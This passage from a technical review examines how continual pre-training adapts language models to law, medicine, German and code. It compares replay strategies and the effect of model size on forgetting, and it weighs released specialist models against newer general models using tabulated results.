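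Studies also disagree partly because they train for different lengths of time. *FOREVER* (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on a series of tasks and found that its loss on earlier tasks rose about seven times as fast at first as it did later. A short experiment therefore measures mostly the early, fast rise. A long one with replay may continue until general loss falls again, and the critical mixture ratio is based on that later fall. Bethune and colleagues stopped training each model at its best domain loss, which can also mean that models of different sizes receive different amounts of training, as happened in the bar-exam study.

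There is a plausible mechanism by which size itself could reduce forgetting. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, analysed a simple network that learns a mixture of tasks. A network of width N keeps the N most valuable features, where a feature's value is the frequency of its task multiplied by how much the feature explains. Once a wide network has learned the common tasks, they produce only weak updates, which leave the features of rare tasks intact. In one test, the researchers withheld a rare task, sometimes for 1,280 steps or more at a time. Narrow networks lost what they had learned about the task before it reappeared, while wide ones retained it.

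Larger language models, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, also showed less interference between tasks, though only during pre-training. In a second stage with a little replay, general text corresponds to the rare task, so a larger model should forget less of it. Domain-only training includes no general text, so under the theory general features have no lasting protection, although the pressure to replace them is weaker in a wide network.

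Larger models probably lose less accuracy in ordinary domain training, but size reduces forgetting much less than replay does. Moving from 4 to 9 billion parameters lowered the rise in general loss on German from 0.521 to 0.420, while giving the smaller model 17 percent replay lowered it to 0.036. Marek and colleagues also found that replay had a far larger effect than size.

### Replay without the original text

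People who adapt a released model usually need a substitute for its pre-training data. Thede and Chen used Nemotron's general corpus as replay for the Qwen models. When they trained the 9-billion-parameter model on German, 17 percent replay removed 92 percent of the rise in general loss but only about half of the drop in accuracy. They measured general loss on the same corpus they replayed, so part of the improvement in loss could have come from the model learning that corpus rather than keeping its older abilities.

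Marek and colleagues had the model generate its own replay text and penalised any change in its predictions on that text, instead of training on it as ordinary data. This nearly eliminated forgetting in a 205-million-parameter model trained on mathematics and in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on Verilog, a language for designing chips. In the Llama test, ordinary next-token training on a substitute corpus made forgetting worse, but the penalty worked equally well with the substitute corpus and the self-generated text.

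Replay can also save compute. A lower learning rate reduces forgetting without replay, but in these experiments the number of steps needed to reach the target loss was inversely proportional to the rate. Mixing in general text let Marek and colleagues use a high rate and reach the target quickly with little forgetting.

### Adjusting replay during training

Thede and Chen's method, Replay on Demand, chooses the mixture at every step instead of fixing it in advance. It begins with a batch of candidates twice as large as needed, half domain text and half general text, and scores each passage by

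- its current loss minus the loss of a model already specialised in the domain, if it is domain text;
- its current loss minus the original model's loss, if it is general text.

The first score estimates how much the model has left to learn from the passage, and the second measures how much it has forgotten. The model then trains on the highest-scoring half of the candidates. General text starts with scores of zero, so early training is almost all domain text. By the end, replay made up 19 to 32 percent of each batch, with more of it from the subjects the model was forgetting fastest.

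These are the results for the 12-billion-parameter Nemotron, with about 12.5 billion training tokens in every run:

| Replay | Legal loss | Rise in general loss | German loss | Rise in general loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.972 | 0.553 | 1.793 | 0.407 |
| Fixed, 10% (law) or 17% (German) | 0.967 | 0.125 | 1.810 | 0.122 |
| Fixed, 20% or 32% | 0.970 | 0.082 | 1.813 | 0.077 |
| Fixed, 50% or 65% | 0.992 | 0.024 | 1.872 | 0.051 |
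| On demand, averaging 21% or 24% | 0.967 | 0.071 | 1.788 | 0.073 |

The results from fixed mixtures are already strong evidence against domain-only training at this scale. On legal text, up to 20 percent replay did not raise domain loss, even though it displaced legal tokens, and it prevented 85 percent of the rise in general loss. On German, 17 percent replay raised domain loss by 0.017.

The further gain from adjusting the mixture is smaller. Thede and Chen emphasise that their method cut legal forgetting by 43 percent relative to a fixed replay share of 10 percent, but it used twice as much replay on average. The cut is 13 percent relative to the 20 percent mixture. The German result is better, with domain loss 0.025 lower than with the 32 percent mixture and about the same forgetting.

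The adaptive method also uses more compute than a fixed mixture trained on the same number of tokens. Scoring two candidates for every passage used takes two extra forward passes, which add about two-thirds to the training compute. The method also needs the specialised model, which Thede and Chen made with a complete domain-only run. Fixed mixtures trained on about twice as many tokens reached a legal loss of 0.976 and a German loss of 1.808. These were still slightly worse than the adaptive runs' losses, but the fixed mixtures showed slightly less forgetting. The main practical benefit of the adaptive method is that it reaches a good balance in one run, whereas searching over replay shares would take several.

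### Reusing a small model's schedule

To avoid scoring passages with a large model, Thede and Chen recorded the batches that a smaller model had selected and trained a larger model on the same sequence. They tested this only on German:

| Larger model | Replay | German loss | Rise in general loss | Drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | Schedule from 4 billion | 1.795 | 0.019 | 5.2 |
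| | Fixed, 32% | 1.807 | 0.019 | 3.9 |
| Nemotron, 30 billion | Schedule from 12 billion | 1.805 | 0.076 | 2.7 |
| | Fixed, 32% | 1.818 | 0.130 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion | Schedule from 4 billion | 1.751 | 0.024 | 5.0 |
| | Fixed, 32% | 1.753 | 0.027 | 4.4 |

In every comparison, the borrowed schedules gave lower German loss than the fixed mixture and no higher general loss, but the fixed mixture kept more benchmark accuracy. Thede and Chen also ran the full method at 9 billion parameters, where the borrowed schedule did about as well as the model's own schedule. They did not run the full method on the two largest models.

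A schedule from one model can therefore work on a model almost nine times as large, at least when both are trained on the same text. It is less clear that the order of the batches matters. The 4-billion-parameter model's run averaged 18 percent replay, and a fixed mixture with that share might have done as well on the 35-billion-parameter model. Comparing the schedule with the fixed mixture would show whether a developer needs to copy the whole schedule or only its average share.

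## Evidence from domain tasks and released specialist models

A developer who adapts a model usually wants better answers in the domain, not a lower loss. Loss is an average over every token in a text, including stock phrases that are easy to predict, but a correct answer may depend on only a few tokens. In *SaulLM-7B*, Colombo, Pires and colleagues (2024) continued training the general model Mistral 7B on legal text. The model's median perplexity on new legal documents fell from 9.20 to 8.69. Perplexity here is the exponential of the loss, so the loss fell by 0.057, or 2.6 percent. This could happen if every token became 6 percent more probable, which would change few answers. It could also happen if the model tripled the probability of one token in twenty and left the rest alone, which would change many answers if those tokens were the names of statutes and the outcomes of cases.

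Small changes in loss can also add up over a long answer. The probability of a particular 200-token answer is the product of 200 token probabilities, so lowering its average loss per token by 0.01 multiplies that probability by e², or about 7. This is only a rough guide, because most questions have many acceptable answers, but it shows how a task score can rise sharply while the loss hardly changes.

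Models with nearly equal loss can also differ in ability. Meta's researchers trained two 13-billion-parameter versions of *Code Llama*, one with ordinary next-token prediction and one that also learned to fill gaps in the middle of a file. Their test losses were 0.372 and 0.373. With 100 attempts per problem, the ordinary version solved 57.9 percent of the HumanEval programming problems and the gap-filling version solved 54.6 percent. The average difference over six such scores was 1.1 points at 13 billion parameters and 0.6 points at 7 billion. These differences are small, but a scaling law for loss would predict none.

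### Medical style before medical knowledge

In their clinical study, *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll and colleagues tracked two measures of usefulness through the same training runs. They started with eight of Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen models, four from Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and four from Qwen3 (0.6 to 8 billion). They trained each model for one pass over 9.5 billion tokens of German medical web text and saved 18 checkpoints per run.

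Training on raw text can weaken a model's ability to follow instructions, so they merged each checkpoint with the original model by spherical interpolation:

w = [sin((1 − t)θ)·w_old + sin(tθ)·w_new] / sin θ

Here w_old and w_new are a block of parameters before and after medical training, θ is the angle between them, and t runs from 0 (all old) to 1 (all new). When θ is small, the result is close to an ordinary weighted average. They varied t between layers and used 0.5 for the remaining parameters. Merging sometimes made a large difference. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 71 to 58 percent after medical training, and merging raised it to 72 percent. All the results below are for merged models, so they reflect only part of the change that training made.

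For the first measure, the models answered multiple-choice medical questions. For the second, each checkpoint and its original model wrote answers to 216 open-ended medical prompts, and another language model, GPT-5-mini, chose the better answer or declared a tie. Doll and colleagues fitted each series of scores with a curve that rises towards a ceiling,

y = y0 + (A − y0)·(1 − e^(−x/τ))

where x is the number of training tokens, y0 the starting score and A the ceiling. The model reaches 90 percent of the fitted gain after τ·ln 10 tokens. They also fitted this curve to a measure that needs no judge, the difference between the frequencies of tokens in the checkpoint's answers and in the original model's.

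| Measure | Median tokens to 90% of the gain | Models with a usable fit |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's preferences | 1.7 billion | 8 of 8 |
| Token frequencies in answers | 1.9 billion | 5 of 8 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 3.5 billion | 6 of 8 |

Preferences levelled off in about half as many tokens as accuracy. The evidence for this difference is only suggestive, because just six models had usable fits on both measures. Preferences levelled off first in five of them (p = 0.06). The learning rate fell during each run, so the token counts might change with a different schedule. But the schedule can't easily explain why two measures of the same checkpoints differ.

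The early gains seem to have been mostly in style. GPT-5-mini's ratings of helpfulness, clarity and engagement soon stopped improving, while its ratings of factuality kept rising along with multiple-choice accuracy. This pattern was clearest in the Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and all the ratings changed much less in Qwen3. A model trained on only one or two billion tokens could therefore sound like a clinician while gaining little medical knowledge.

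Doll and colleagues did not report the loss on medical text, so their study doesn't directly compare loss with usefulness. It does show that a scaling law for loss would need a different conversion for each measure of usefulness. They also ran no control on general German text, so some of the gain may come from better German. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved from 51 to 55 percent on a German test of completing everyday descriptions, which has little to do with medicine.

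### Which models gained

The largest relative gains in multiple-choice accuracy came within the first 4 billion tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model gained the most in the Qwen2.5 generation, and the 0.6-billion-parameter model gained the most in Qwen3. The smallest Qwen2.5 model ended slightly below its starting accuracy, and the largest Qwen3 model barely changed. Because the best results were at opposite ends of the size range, they don't support a simple rule about which size benefits.

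In a third test, as in the multiple-choice tests, only the same two models clearly scored above their originals. This test used 180 German prompts from HealthBench, with scoring criteria written by doctors. The 7-billion-parameter model rose from about 0.155 to 0.18, and the 0.6-billion-parameter model from about 0.01 to between 0.02 and 0.05. Three of the four Qwen3 models ended below their starting scores, including two that the judge had preferred to their originals. The individual scores are noisy because there were few prompts and most were machine translations.

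Doll and colleagues also compared each adapted model with the next larger model in its generation, which had no medical training. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's preference score against the 14-billion-parameter model rose from 0.26 to 0.46, close to parity. The 3-billion-parameter model's score against the 7-billion-parameter model rose only from 0.07 to 0.16. On multiple-choice questions, the two smaller Qwen3 models reached about 85 percent of the next larger model's accuracy, and the two larger ones reached more than 92 percent.

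They conclude that larger models close more of the gap, but the steps between released sizes also shrink, from a 2.8-fold increase (0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters) to a 1.75-fold increase (8 to 14 billion). They point out one exception, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reached over 93 percent of the next model's accuracy, but that next model was only twice as large. Step size could therefore explain much of the multiple-choice trend, though it explains the large difference in preference scores less convincingly.

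Earlier work by the same group included larger models. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) adapted models with 7 to 24 billion parameters through training and merging. Adaptation raised the 7-billion-parameter models' win rate against a general 24-billion-parameter model about 3.5-fold. The adapted models also mixed languages more often and wrote longer answers.

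### Gain per operation is not an allocation rule

The clinical study suggests that the compute-optimal behaviour described by Hoffmann and colleagues extends to continual pre-training. Its evidence is that the gain in preferences per operation falls steeply as models get larger. In the next table, the gain is the win rate against the original model minus 50 percent. The last column shows the total gain, which is the gain per 10^20 operations multiplied by the compute in units of 10^20.

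| Model | Second-stage compute | Gain per 10^20 operations | Implied total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 2.0 × 10^19 | 63 points | 13 points |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 4.0 × 10^20 | 5 points | 20 points |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 2.5 × 10^19 | 46 points | 11 points |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 2.1 × 10^20 | 4 points | 8 points |

Gain per operation fell mostly because every model trained on the same number of tokens, so compute grew roughly in proportion to model size. If each Qwen2.5 model had gained the same number of points, gain per operation would have fallen 20-fold from the smallest to the largest. It fell about 13-fold because the largest model gained more points than the smallest.

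A compute-optimal allocation depends on which model performs best for a given budget, not on which improves most over its own starting point. The compute used to train the smallest Qwen2.5 model on all 9.5 billion tokens would have trained the 7-billion-parameter model on about 480 million. The larger model would almost certainly have been better, since it scored 65.5 percent on the full German version of the MMLU exam questions before any medical training, while the smallest scored 37.0 percent after all of it. As in the other experiments with existing models, the largest available model is usually the best choice for quality. Doll and colleagues make a stronger case for small models on cost and hardware needs, since a hospital may not be able to run a large one.

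### Code Llama, 2023

The released specialist models cover a wider range of sizes, up to 70 billion parameters for *Code Llama*. Meta adapted the smaller Llama 2 models on 500 billion tokens and the largest on 1 trillion. The mixture was 85 percent code, 8 percent text about code and 7 percent general text. Training went through the code about twice for the smaller models, which implies about four passes for the largest. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt on HumanEval and on MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises.

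| Parameters | HumanEval, Llama 2 | HumanEval, Code Llama | MBPP, Llama 2 | MBPP, Code Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 12.2 | 33.5 | 20.8 | 41.4 |
| 13 billion | 20.1 | 36.0 | 27.6 | 47.0 |
| 34 billion | 22.6 | 48.8 | 33.8 | 55.0 |
| 70 billion | 30.5 | 53.0 | 45.4 | 62.4 |

Code training helped at every size, and it made the 7-billion-parameter model about as good as the general model with ten times the parameters. Whether the benefit grows with size depends on the measure. On HumanEval, the gain in points was about the same, at 21 for the smallest model and 23 for the largest. Training multiplied the smallest model's score by 2.7 but the largest model's by only 1.7. As a share of the problems that the general model failed, the gain grew from 24 to 32 percent. Using loss does not remove this ambiguity, but it gives a common unit in which to fit an exponent.

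The four models differed in training recipe as well as in size and number of tokens. The 34-billion-parameter model did not learn to fill gaps, and the two largest models had a lower learning rate. Only the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters had closely matched recipes, and two points are too few to establish a scaling law.

Training on a further 100 billion tokens, three-quarters of them Python, raised HumanEval scores by another 4 to 7 points and MBPP scores by 1 to 6. These gains are much smaller than those from the first stage, but the second stage was at most a fifth as long and reused Python files the models had already been trained on.

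### SaulLM, 2024

The SaulLM legal models, from the company Equall and its partners, differ even more in how they were made. The 7-billion-parameter model started from Mistral 7B and trained on 30 billion legal tokens, with about 2 percent general replay. In *SaulLM-54B & SaulLM-141B*, Colombo, Pires and colleagues (2024) started from the two Mixtral mixture-of-experts models, again used about 2 percent replay, and added 5 percent mathematics, which leaves at most 93 percent legal text. All three training mixtures also contained an unstated amount of instruction data, so the exact share of legal text is unknown.

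The amount of legal text in the larger runs is also unclear. The paper's listed sources total about 520 billion tokens before cleaning, its abstract gives over 540 billion, and the abstract Colombo and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference gives over 400 billion. For the 7-billion-parameter model, cleaning had reduced 94 billion tokens to 30 billion. The reported computing time, about 160,000 chip-hours at 40 percent utilisation, would be enough to train both large models on roughly 250 billion tokens each. They were therefore probably trained on far fewer tokens than either abstract gives.

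The most useful evidence is a controlled comparison at 54 billion parameters. Colombo and colleagues gave the same instruction and preference training to the original Mixtral model and to a version further pre-trained on legal text. The legal pre-training improved the score on LegalBench-Instruct, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, by about 7 percent, with gains in all five categories. They did not report this comparison at 141 billion parameters, so we can't tell from it whether the benefit grows with model size.

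The evidence from SaulLM-7B is less direct. After general instruction training, it scored 0.59 on the same benchmark, compared with 0.55 for Mistral's own instruction-tuned model. Adding legal instructions raised the score to 0.61. Mistral had used different instruction data, so the legal text may not account for all of the difference between 0.55 and 0.59. The adapted model also did worse than Mistral's on tasks that require a legal conclusion, which depend more on deduction than on legal knowledge.

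Between the 54- and 141-billion-parameter legal models, scale helped on most tasks but not all. Colombo and colleagues compared their final versions and give the share of tasks on which the smaller model came out ahead:

| Type of task | Smaller model ahead |
|---|---|
| Reaching a legal conclusion | 18.2% |
| Interpreting legal text | 23.7% |
| Recalling rules | 25.0% |
| Spotting legal issues | 0% |
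| Understanding rhetoric | 0% |

They call this inverse scaling, but the paper gives neither the size of the declines nor their statistical uncertainty. Some categories may contain very few tasks. The 25 percent for rules, for example, could be one task out of four. Colombo and colleagues also found that preference training made the 54-billion-parameter model wordier, which caused the scoring program to misread some of its answers on interpretation tasks. A similar problem could make a larger model look worse at law than it is. Both models' training loss was still falling when training ended, which shows that they could still learn more about the text but not that more training would reverse the declines.

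SaulLM's three sizes also differ in base model, data and later training, so plotting them on one curve would not isolate the effect of size. Released models are also a biased sample, because a company has little reason to release a specialist that is no better than its base. In medicine, independent tests suggest that this bias may be considerable. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, 2024) compared ten released medical models with their own base models on questions about clinical notes. The medical models did better in 26.7 percent of the comparisons, tied in 16.7 percent and did worse in 56.7 percent. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that, with the best prompt for each model, only two of seven medical models improved significantly on their bases.

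### Specialists against newer general models

In May 2024, the SaulLM models outperformed GPT-4 and Llama 3 on LegalBench-Instruct, although they were slightly weaker at following general instructions. Comparisons from 2026 suggest that such leads don't last unless developers rebuild the specialist model on a newer base model.

In medicine, *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on 30 benchmarks, leaving out most older medical models as severely outdated. The recent medical models generally did better than their general counterparts, unlike most of the medical models tested in 2024, but general models still had the highest scores. The table gives average win rates against the other models. It includes the general Qwen3 model because it has the same number of parameters as the medical one.

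| Model | Type | Questions with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | General | 0.663 | 0.471 |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 0.624 | 0.639 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | General | 0.603 | 0.516 |
| Baichuan M3, 235 billion | Medical | 0.598 | 0.568 |

The medical model did better than the general Qwen3 model only on open-ended tasks, so here too the result depends on the measure. These medical models also had various kinds of specialised training, so their results don't isolate the effect of continual pre-training.

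The legal results are similar. In *LexRubric*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) scored 18 models on open-ended questions about Chinese law. The best general model, Kimi K2.6, scored 75.2 percent, while SaulLM-54B scored 9.0 percent and SaulLM-7B 5.7 percent. That gap greatly exaggerates how far the SaulLM models have fallen behind, because their developers trained them mainly on English-language law. LegalOne-8B, a recent Chinese legal model, is a fairer example. It scored 65.1 percent and beat several much larger general models, including GPT-5.2 at 56.4 percent. On the 117 hardest questions, however, GPT-5.2 scored 40.1 percent and LegalOne 36.7 percent. Several of the benchmark's creators also helped to build LegalOne, so an independent test would be useful.

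*Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found the same difference between older and newer specialist models. Two older specialists averaged 0.37 and 0.45 on another legal benchmark, compared with 0.75 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. But the paper's own newly trained legal model scored 0.689 on the part that tests knowledge of the law, ahead of Gemini's 0.644.

The same domain training may improve a newer base model less than an older one. In the clinical study, Doll and colleagues used the same corpus and settings for both generations of Qwen. Preference scores against the original models typically levelled off between 0.61 and 0.70 for Qwen2.5, but between 0.53 and 0.64 for Qwen3. The largest Qwen3 model finished slightly below its original.
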